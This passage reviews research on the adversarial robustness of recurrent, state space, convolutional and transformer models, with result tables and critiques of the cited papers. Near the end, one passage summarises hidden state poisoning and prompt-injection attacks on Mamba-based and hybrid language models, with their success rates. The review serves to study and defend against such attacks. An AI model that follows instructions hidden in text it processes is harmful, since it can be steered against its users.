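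The choice of attack can also change which of two models with the same kind of layers appears more robust. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each with different random seeds. After ordinary training, on all four datasets, an attack that took substitutes from word embeddings succeeded more often against BERT, while one that took them from a BERT language model succeeded more often against RoBERTa. On IMDB, the first attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against BERT and 34.3% against RoBERTa, and the second succeeded 76.6% of the time against BERT and 81.5% against RoBERTa.

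Changing the defence can do the same. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* compared BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a larger embedding model, by attacking whole test sets. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on a set of film reviews. During training, PGD here alters the embeddings, and temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by about 10 before turning them into probabilities.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
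|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| PGD on embeddings | 12.9 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 38.1 | 43.4 | 49.4 | 41.9 |

BERT ranked last without a defence, first with PGD and last with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling added 34 to 40 points, while the best and worst models with it were 11 points apart, so the defence mattered more than the model. If the models did not divide their logits by 10 at test time, their probabilities would be more extreme and would give TextFooler less guidance, so part of the gain could come from a harder search.

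Both benchmarks, like most recent comparisons, cover only pretrained transformers, so they do not test whether the LSTM's lead over the CNN holds under a standardised attack. Bouri and Saoud's 2025 IMDB results are consistent with that lead, since the CNN was clearly ahead only with IBP.

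## Adding attention to recurrent models

Few experiments add attention to a recurrent model and then attack both versions. The Arabic experiment used attention in place of recurrence, and Hsieh and colleagues attacked an LSTM with an attention layer but not the same LSTM without one. In the closest work on text, researchers trained LSTMs against small changes to their embeddings or attention scores, but reported accuracy only on unaltered text. The best evidence on accuracy under attack comes from image classifiers built on a linear recurrence. The model with attention was usually more accurate under attack, but in some settings it lost much of its apparent robustness when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

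### Perturbed embeddings

The LSTM that Miyato and colleagues trained had no attention. They first taught it to predict the next word in film reviews, then trained it to classify them while shifting each review's embeddings s by

r = −ε g/‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The training loss adds the loss at s + r to the ordinary one. Their virtual version replaces the correct label y with the model's own output. It looks for the shift that changes this output most, and adds the penalty

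KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when the two sets of probabilities p and q agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

| Training | Error on clean IMDB reviews (%) |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39 |
| Random perturbation | 7.20 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 6.21 |
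| Random perturbation, with unlabelled reviews | 6.78 |
| Virtual adversarial perturbation, with unlabelled reviews | 5.91 |

Random shifts helped much less than adversarial ones because, with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and barely changes the loss. But the virtual method did not always help. On Rotten Tomatoes, a small set of short film review sentences, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, probably because the penalty on the large amount of unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the few labelled sentences.

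These error rates are for clean text. The only measurement on altered inputs is the model's loss on test reviews after a one-step shift of the embeddings. The virtual method kept this loss low throughout, but with the adversarial method it eventually rose again. Miyato and colleagues attributed the rise to overfitting on the labelled reviews. Rice and colleagues later studied a similar decline in image classifiers under the name robust overfitting.

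### Perturbed attention scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, perturbed the attention scores of a bidirectional LSTM instead of its embeddings. The attention in their model is simpler than self-attention, with one score per word and one weighted average for the whole text:

scoreₜ = c · tanh(W hₜ + b)

output = Σₜ aₜ hₜ

Here hₜ is the LSTM's state at word t, the matrix W and the vectors b and c are learned, and softmax turns the scores into the weights aₜ. For tasks with a question, the scores also depend on the question's final state.

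The perturbation has the same form as before, r = ε g/‖g‖, but g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Training minimises the sum of the losses with the original and perturbed scores. Suppose a text has two words with scores of 2 and 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss would rise if weight moved from the first word to the second. A perturbation of length 1 lowers the first score by 0.71 and raises the second by the same amount, which changes the weights to 0.64 and 0.36.

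In a variant, Kitada and Iyatomi build the perturbation from the differences between each word's score and every other word's score. They rescale each word's vector of differences to length 1, so that even a text whose words have similar scores gets a sizeable perturbation.

They tested six ways of training the same model on ten datasets. The table leaves out a second way of perturbing embeddings, which gave almost the same results as the one shown. Scores are F1 for the four classification tasks at the top, accuracy for the four question-answering tasks, and micro-F1 for the two entailment tasks at the bottom. All scores are multiplied by 100.

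| Dataset | No perturbation | Embeddings | Attention, random | Attention, adversarial | Attention, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| IMDB | 88.8 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| AG News | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| CNN news | 65.0 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
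| bAbI, task 2 | 45.1 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| SNLI | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| MultiNLI | 60.3 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.3 |

Adversarially perturbing the attention scores did at least as well as perturbing the embeddings on every dataset, but so did adding random noise to the scores. Random noise produced about two thirds or more of the best variant's gain on each dataset. Most of the benefit therefore comes from perturbing the scores at all, and a smaller part from choosing the worst direction.

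Every score in the table is for clean text. Kitada and Iyatomi describe their models as more robust partly because accuracy hardly changed when they trained with a larger ε, while models trained on perturbed embeddings got worse. But this comparison measures sensitivity to a training setting, not resistance to an attacker. The difference is also to be expected, because the attention output remains a weighted average of the LSTM's states however much the attention scores change, whereas a shift in the embeddings can take the model's input arbitrarily far from any real text.

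The label-free version gave similar results. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) applied the Kullback–Leibler penalty to attention scores and trained on up to eight times as much unlabelled as labelled text. On IMDB, this raised F1 on clean reviews from 88.8 to 92.5, but applying the same penalty to the embeddings gave 92.2. On SST, the two methods differed by 0.14 points, or roughly three sentences out of 1,821.

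Neither study attacked a model by substituting words, and every model in each study had attention, including the one trained without perturbation. The studies show how to train an LSTM with attention for better clean accuracy, but they can't show whether adding attention makes an LSTM easier or harder to fool.

### A linear recurrence, with and without attention

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, did attack their models, and used several kinds of adversarial training. State space models carry a state forward like an LSTM, but the update is linear:

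hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B xₖ

yₖ = C hₖ

Here xₖ is the input at position k, hₖ the state and yₖ the output. Unlike the simple recurrent layer, this update has no function that squashes the numbers into a fixed range. Substituting each state into the next gives

yₖ = CB xₖ + CAB xₖ₋₁ + CA²B xₖ₋₂ + …

If A, B and C are fixed, this is a convolution whose filter is as long as the sequence. The nonlinear functions come between the recurrences, not inside them.

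The five models differ in how they use this recurrence:

- S4 runs a separate recurrence for each feature, with fixed A, B and C, and then mixes the features with a linear layer.
- DSS does the same with a simpler, diagonal A.
- S5 feeds all the features into one recurrence and has no separate linear layer to mix them.
- Mamba computes B, C and the step size from the current input, so how much it remembers depends on what it reads.
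- Mega puts an attention layer after a recurrence that works like a moving average.

Qi and colleagues fed the models images one pixel at a time. A CIFAR-10 photograph became a sequence of 1,024 positions with three numbers each, and a handwritten digit from MNIST became 784 positions with one number each. The models were small, with four layers for CIFAR-10, two for MNIST and 128 features throughout. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, about the usual 8/255, and by up to 0.3 on MNIST.

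### PGD training and TRADES

The two main training methods both used ten-step attacks. PGD training is the method of Mądry and colleagues, in which the model learns only from attacked images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β × the maximum over δ in S of KL( p(· | xᵢ) ‖ p(· | xᵢ + δ) ) ]

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the right-hand term penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. A larger β puts more weight on consistency. Qi and colleagues set β to 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST.

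Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked version. PGD training uses only the attacked image, so its loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. TRADES adds the loss on the clean image, 0.11, to β times the divergence between the two predictions, 0.23. With β = 6, the total is 1.46. The divergence is the same penalty that Miyato and colleagues used on text, and the attack that maximises it does not use the true label.

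### Results on CIFAR-10

Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack. Qi and colleagues saved each model when its PGD accuracy on the test images was highest, which slightly inflates the PGD scores.

| Model | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 / 10.4 / 1.0 | 64.7 / 36.2 / 30.9 | 63.9 / 36.0 / 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 / 11.4 / 0.6 | 64.9 / 37.3 / 31.7 | 65.1 / 37.4 / 32.6 |
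| S5 | 70.3 / 7.6 / 0.5 | 53.9 / 31.5 / 28.9 | 57.7 / 31.3 / 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 / 5.8 / 0.4 | 58.7 / 36.0 / 33.1 | 60.9 / 34.8 / 29.9 |
| Mega (with attention) | 79.1 / 3.9 / 0.8 | 72.5 / 40.5 / 25.8 | 71.0 / 43.7 / 37.5 |

Attention gave no protection after ordinary training. Mega had the lowest accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack reduced all five models to 1% or less.

Mega lost the least clean accuracy under adversarial training. With PGD training it lost 6.5 points, while the other models lost between 11.1 and 16.4. With TRADES it had the highest score in all three columns, and led the next best model under AutoAttack by 4.9 points. It also led under AutoAttack with two faster training methods, by 1.7 and 2.3 points. Qi and colleagues attribute this better balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack to attention.

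They also write that Mega was the most accurate model under both attacks after adversarial training. With PGD training, that is true only for the PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, Mega had the lowest accuracy of the five models, at 25.8%, and Mamba had the highest, at 33.1%. Mega's accuracy was 14.7 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the other models' accuracy was 2.6 to 5.7 points lower.

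Besides adding attention, Mega has a different kind of recurrence from S4 and a wider feed-forward part, and Qi and colleagues report a single result for each setting. Comparing S4 with and without the same attention layer would have been a cleaner test. In their comparison of Mamba with S4, Mamba did better under AutoAttack after PGD training but slightly worse after TRADES. These mixed results give little support to their conclusion that parameters computed from the input don't help.

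### Attacked digits that were easier than clean ones

On MNIST, PGD training produced a more extreme version of the pattern seen in the Arabic classifiers. S4 correctly classified 53.3% of clean digits, 99.9% of digits attacked with PGD and 0.3% of digits attacked with AutoAttack. All five models scored at least 99.8% under PGD and less than 1% under AutoAttack.

Qi and colleagues suggest that digits contain so little information that the models learned features of the attack itself. Label leaking would be a more specific explanation, because PGD uses the true label to choose its changes and the models could have learned to infer the label from them. Kurakin and colleagues saw this effect mainly with one-step attacks, but a limit of 0.3 on a digit allows changes large enough to reveal the label. Choosing the saved version by its score under PGD would also favour the models that were best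 at inferring the label this way.

TRADES removed the problem on clean MNIST digits, where every model scored above 98%. This is consistent with label leaking as the cause, because the attack used in TRADES training doesn't use the label. But TRADES also trains on clean digits, which could have been enough to remove the problem. When the TRADES-trained models were tested with AutoAttack, S4 and DSS reached about 89%, S5 81.2% and Mamba 53.0%. Mega, the model with attention, reached only 11.1%, although it had scored 99.1% under PGD.

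### Robust overfitting

During PGD training on CIFAR-10, Mega's accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5% after 39 of 180 epochs, then fell to 30.7% by the end. Every other model lost less than one point. At the end of training, Mega's accuracy was over 40 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With TRADES, this gap was over 20 points, but accuracy on attacked test images fell by only one point.

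Under AutoAttack, Mega's accuracy fell only from 25.8% at the PGD peak to 25.3% at the end of the same run. Nearly all of the ten-point decline under PGD was therefore in robustness that was already absent under AutoAttack at the peak. Another checkpoint might have scored higher under AutoAttack, but Qi and colleagues evaluated only these two.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Mega's accuracy did fall after PGD training, from 11.3% to 2.8% under PGD and from 5.9% to 1.1% under AutoAttack. Mamba also lost about half its accuracy under AutoAttack, from 4.1% to 1.9%, so layers other than attention can overfit in this way too. S4, DSS and S5 hardly changed, but their accuracy had less room to fall. They scored between 3.2% and 3.4% in a task with 50 classes, where guessing gives 2%.

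To find the source of the overfitting, Qi and colleagues measured how much the clean and attacked versions of an image differed before and after each part of a trained network. The recurrence increased the difference in every model, while linear layers and attention reduced it. After PGD training, Mega's attention removed more than 90% of the difference on training images but only about 60% on test images. No other part showed such a gap. This is the most direct evidence that the overfitting came from attention rather than another part of Mega.

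### Why a linear recurrence might resist training

Qi and colleagues explain the results with a theorem about how far an attack can move the recurrence's output. For fixed A, B and C and a sequence of length L, it places the expected squared change in the output between

μ² c₁ Σⱼ |λ_min|ʲ⁻¹ (CB)² and M c₂ Σⱼ |λ_max|ʲ⁻¹ (CB)²

where j runs from 1 to L, μ is the average change to the inputs, M limits their average squared change, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and λ_min and λ_max are the eigenvalues of A with the smallest and largest absolute values. They conclude that the error cannot fall below a certain level and accumulates with the length of the sequence, which limits what adversarial training can achieve.

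The accumulation is easy to see when the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1. If the attacker raises one input by 0.031, the output ten steps later rises by only 0.011. If the attacker raises every input by that amount, the changes in the output add up to 0.031/(1 − 0.9), or 0.31.

The theorem is less secure, because one step of the printed proof would require (0.5 CB)² to be at least 0.5 (CB)² when A = 0.5, which is false. The lower limit can also change during training, because the model can shrink B and C. The argument works better in a simpler form. A linear recurrence responds to a given change in the same way whatever else the image contains, so it cannot weaken the attack without also weakening any useful signal of the same shape. An attention layer can respond to the same change differently depending on the rest of the image.

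Linearity alone can't explain why S4 and DSS stopped at about 31% accuracy, because an ordinary convolution is linear in the same sense and convolutional networks gain a great deal from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained a much larger convolutional network that kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The small size of S4 and DSS, or the way they read a photograph one pixel at a time, may matter as much as linearity.

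For Mamba, Qi and colleagues predict that errors can grow without limit. They argue that B̄, the input matrix after conversion to discrete steps, becomes infinite as the step size Δ approaches zero. This appears to be a mistake. With one number each for A and B, the formula is

B̄ = (exp(ΔA) − 1) / (ΔA) × ΔB

With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this gives 0.00995, and the result approaches zero as Δ does. In practice, however, Mamba's recurrence increased the difference between clean and attacked images by a factor of more than 40 after TRADES training. One possible reason is that an attacker who changes Mamba's input also changes the parameters that process it.

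### A gate instead of attention

Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helped because it rescales the recurrence's output depending on the input. They therefore tried a cheaper way to do this in S4 and DSS, which they call adaptive scaling:

yₖ ← σ(L₁ yₖ) ⊙ yₖ + σ(L₂ yₖ)

L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps, ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU or a sigmoid. With a sigmoid, the left-hand term works like a gate in an LSTM. Unlike attention, it uses only the output at the current position.

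The table shows CIFAR-10 results with ReLU, again as clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Model | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 / 36.2 / 30.9 | 63.9 / 36.0 / 30.6 |
| S4 with scaling | 69.2 / 38.1 / 32.8 | 68.7 / 40.2 / 35.9 |
| DSS | 64.9 / 37.3 / 31.7 | 65.1 / 37.4 / 32.6 |
| DSS with scaling | 70.4 / 40.7 / 28.5 | 69.4 / 41.2 / 37.6 |
| Mega | 72.5 / 40.5 / 25.8 | 71.0 / 43.7 / 37.5 |

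With TRADES, scaling raised DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.0 points, which brought it level with Mega. The scaled model's accuracy under PGD fell by less than one point between its peak and the end of training, so it avoided Mega's overfitting. Scaling also improved clean accuracy by more than four points in every case.

In one case the gate had the same side effect as attention. After PGD training, DSS with scaling gained 3.4 points under PGD but lost 3.2 under AutoAttack. It gained about two points under AutoAttack with a sigmoid or tanh in place of ReLU.

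On Tiny-ImageNet, scaling left S4 well below Mega, which uses attention. With PGD training, scaling raised S4's clean accuracy from 12.3% to 12.6% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 3.6%, while Mega reached 28.1% and 5.9%. Tiny-ImageNet sequences have 4,096 positions, and direct access to distant positions may matter more there than rescaling. Some of the gain from scaling on CIFAR-10 could come from model size, because the gate adds two learned maps to every layer and Qi and colleagues do not report a model with the same number of extra weights but no gate.

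### From pixels to words

Errors accumulate in a linear recurrence because the attacker can push all 1,024 positions slightly in the same direction. A word substitution attack usually changes a few positions by a large amount. The theorem about small average changes has little bearing on such an attack, and how quickly a single large change fades from the state probably matters more.

Attention's advantage may also come partly from the pixel order. In a photograph read row by row, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 steps apart. A recurrence has to carry information across that distance, while attention can compare the two pixels directly. In a sentence, related words are mostly close together, so attention might add less.

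TRADES did best for Mega on CIFAR-10, but it has done poorly on text. When Wang and colleagues tested it on news classification, an LSTM trained with TRADES was no more robust than one trained normally. Their own defence, which has a similar consistency term but trains on real word substitutions, worked far better. Keeping a model's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs close therefore works for both images and text, provided the training attack resembles the real one.

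In the image experiments, PGD overstated the robustness of the attention model more than that of the others. A gradient attack on a text model with attention could be misleading in the same way, so a comparison with a plain LSTM needs an attack that searches using the model's outputs. The image results do not show that the model with attention would be more robust in such a comparison.

### State space models on text and time series

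Bouri and Saoud describe their 2025 work as the first study of S4's robustness in text classification. They trained S4 with the same sensitivity penalty as their LSTM and CNN, rather than on attacked texts. The penalty is easy to compute for S4 because the recurrence is linear, so the output changes at the same rate everywhere and the limits on sensitivity come directly from the matrices. As with their LSTM, though, these limits cover only one step of the recurrence.

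*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) used adversarial training on a time series forecasting model without attention. The attacker tried to make the forecast as wrong as possible without being detected. On river flow data, adversarial training lowered the average error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it lowered the error without an attack even more, from 10.62 to 7.35. The error added by the attack therefore grew from 1.44 to 2.75. On traffic data, the added error shrank by about 8%.

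Work on language models that combine recurrence with attention has so far tested already trained models instead of training them adversarially. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* studies short phrases that erase information about earlier text from a model's state. Mamba multiplies its old state by factors that depend on the current word. If six consecutive words each reduce the state to 30% of its previous value, only 0.07% of the original remains. An attention layer could still access the earlier text directly.

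The tests asked models true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts. Mamba-2.8b answered 61.5% correctly without an attack, and five of the seven attack phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 points. Jamba, a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, stayed almost perfect with all seven. Attention may explain this by recovering the lost information, but so could Jamba's size (52 billion weights) or its additional training to follow instructions. Another hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, was less steady. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 without an attack and between 0.68 and 1.00 with the phrases.

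One automatically optimised sequence did reduce Jamba to guessing. It contained a special control token and had the same effect on Pythia, a plain transformer, so it is weak evidence of a problem with recurrence. The paper relies more on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text that the model processes. Adding a combination of distracting phrases raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for a Llama transformer with 8 billion weights, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for one with 70 billion. The part of this combination most like the phrases that had hurt Mamba, when used alone, raised the score by 0.22 for Jamba, but also by 0.13 for the larger Llama. Jamba was the most vulnerable of the three in every version of this test, but the models differ so much in size and training that the comparison can't show how much of that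 comes from its recurrent layers.

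## Convolutional networks and transformers on images

Researchers can train convolutional networks and transformers from scratch on the same photographs, so the effect of the layers is easier to isolate than in language models with different pretraining. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, turns each patch into an embedding and applies self-attention to the patches. Early comparisons favoured attention. In 2021, Shao and colleagues reported that convolutions seemed to make models easier to attack and that switching to transformers helped. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pretraining also did better on corrupted and otherwise unusual images.

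In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons were typically between ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 25 million weights, and ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The models could also differ in their training data, the number of passes through it and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Size alone might explain the result, since Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks gain more from adversarial training.

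### The matched comparison

Bai and colleagues replaced ViT-B with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, and trained it and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. Without adversarial training, their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, a standard limit for ImageNet, both fell to 0%.

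They then trained both models against a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The usual training recipe for DeiT-S uses AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and heavy data augmentation. Combined with the attack, this augmentation made the images too hard to learn from, and the model reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. Training DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe was stable but lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. AdamW made ResNet-50's training collapse, and heavy augmentation made it unstable.

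One part of the transformer's design did transfer. ResNet-50 normally uses the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU:

GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's rises smoothly from 0.42 to 0.58. Both the attack and the training use gradients, so jumps in slope can make adversarial training less effective. The table gives the results in percent.

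| Model | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Changing the activation function closed a nine-point gap under AutoAttack. The remaining difference of 0.01 points is about five images out of 50,000.

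The training recipes still differed, because each model kept its own optimiser and augmentation. A shared recipe would have handicapped one of the models, so the experiment compares how well each can perform with training that suits it.

The ReLU model's low score may also be partly due to the fast single-step training. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists a ResNet-50 with ReLU that reached 34.96% under AutoAttack after slower, standard adversarial training. That score is within 0.6 points of DeiT-S's, with no change to the ResNet's activation function.

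### Pasted patches and unusual photographs

Bai and colleagues also tested an attack that pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. With ordinary training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training had included CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and adding random distortions as well brought it to 52.4%.

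The transformer kept an advantage on unusual images that no attacker had altered. Bai and colleagues used three test sets: ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult real photographs; ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions; and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture but keeps overall shapes. Scores are accuracies in percent, except on ImageNet-C, where they measure error and lower is better.

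| Model | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained to imitate DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

A better training recipe did not close the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and neither did imitating the transformer. A hybrid that fed the output of convolutional layers into a small transformer beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues therefore attribute DeiT-S's advantage to self-attention. The advantage on ImageNet-A was smaller when they trained for 300 passes over the data and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, a convolutional network twice its size with similar clean accuracy. DeiT-S scored 19.2% and ResNet-101 scored 17.6%.

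In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 49 architectures with the same light augmentation and no adversarial training, and found that transformers were more robust to attacks but convolutional networks were more robust to natural noise such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The light augmentation probably explains much of the disagreement about natural noise. With it, the transformer ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of only 66.7% and scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C, where higher is better in this study. With a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy was 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score was 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's 41.4. Training both architectures with the same settings can therefore also bias a comparison.

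The transformers resisted attacks better than the convolutional networks mostly when the changes to the image were very small. In the worst case over several kinds of attack, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at the smallest limits, which included an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5/255, and less than 0.1% at the next larger limits. Under PGD, DeiT beat ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

Tang and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images, from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 and from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-C, the convolutional networks got worse while the transformers improved slightly, possibly because the attacked images gave the transformers some of the variety that the light augmentation lacked.

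### Training against one attack and testing with another

The comparisons of adversarially trained models so far used the same ℓ∞ limit in training and testing. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, also tested their models against attacks not used in training. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, then attacked each model under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits.

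An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of all the changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set it to 40, which lets the attacker turn about 13 pixels from black to white or change all 3,072 numbers in the image by 0.013. Training used an ℓ∞ limit, which let each number change by up to 0.031. A model can therefore learn to resist faint changes everywhere and still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

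The table gives CIFAR-10 results for nine of the models. An image counts towards the worst-case score only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Model | Kind | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
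| MLP-Mixer | Neither | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| VGG | Convolutional | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | Transformer | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| WideResNet | Convolutional | 89.5 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| CvT | Hybrid | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

In Liu and colleagues' study, all six convolutional networks were among the top seven models under the ℓ∞ attack used in training. Under ℓ1, the transformer PVTv2 scored 46.14% and the convolutional ResNet 15.90%. They conclude that convolutional networks overfit the attack they trained on, while transformers generalise better to others. But six models with attention scored below VGG, a plain convolutional network, in the worst case, and CvT came last of all 20. MLP-Mixer, which uses no attention, also beat the transformer Swin.

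Model size does not seem to explain the pattern. ResNet and ViTAE, a transformer, both have about 23 million weights, but their worst-case scores were 14.3% and 28.1%. The ℓ1 gap between PVTv2 and ResNet may be smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack only for ℓ∞, and a stronger ℓ1 attack might lower PVTv2's score more than ResNet's.

### Do sparse weights explain the difference?

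Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels. For n training inputs xᵢ and random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1, it is

R = (1/n) × the average over σ of [ the maximum over models f of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A class that can match random labels can also memorise its training data, so good training results promise less about test data. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most Θ, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of ε raises this complexity by at most

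ε Θ d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of values in the input. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. With p = 2, the factor containing d is about 55, while with p = 1 it is 1 whatever the size of the image. Limiting the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, therefore gives a much better guarantee for the same Θ.

Liu and colleagues extend this to a transformer block made of an attention part and a feed-forward part. If the ℓ1 norms of the two parts are at most b₁ and b₂, the term that depends on the attack is

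2ε b₁b₂ / (γ√n)

where γ is the margin by which the model must be right. A limit on the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse weights, meaning that most are close to zero. PVTv2 and CoAtNet had the sparsest weights in the study, and within CoAtNet the attention weights were sparser than the convolutional ones. Liu and colleagues infer that attention makes weights sparse and that sparse weights help robustness carry over to new data and new attacks.

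The bound doesn't support the last step. It concerns how well robustness to an attack carries over from training images to test images under the same attack, but the result to be explained is how robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carries over to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

An ℓ∞ attacker with limit ε can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker with the same limit does best by changing only the input with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by ε times that absolute weight. The sparse weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and the even weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ∞ attack lowers both scores equally, but an ℓ1 attack lowers the sparse classifier's score four times as much.

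Liu and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one, but the bound uses the ℓ1 norm. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves that share unchanged but makes the ℓ1 norm ten times larger. The theorem also treats the attention part as a matrix of limited size, although its entries depend on the image, so an attacker can change them.

Their own experiments give the sparsity explanation limited support. Penalising the ℓ1 norm of ResNet's weights during training raised its robustness by only about 2 points, while it trailed some transformers by 10 to 20. On ImageNet, ResNet's weights were almost as sparse as ViT's (0.92 against 0.95), and ViT's worst-case lead was 4.7 points, smaller than on CIFAR-10, where sparsity differed much more. The sparsity explanation would predict this, but ImageNet also has far more training images, which could have narrowed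 the gap by itself.

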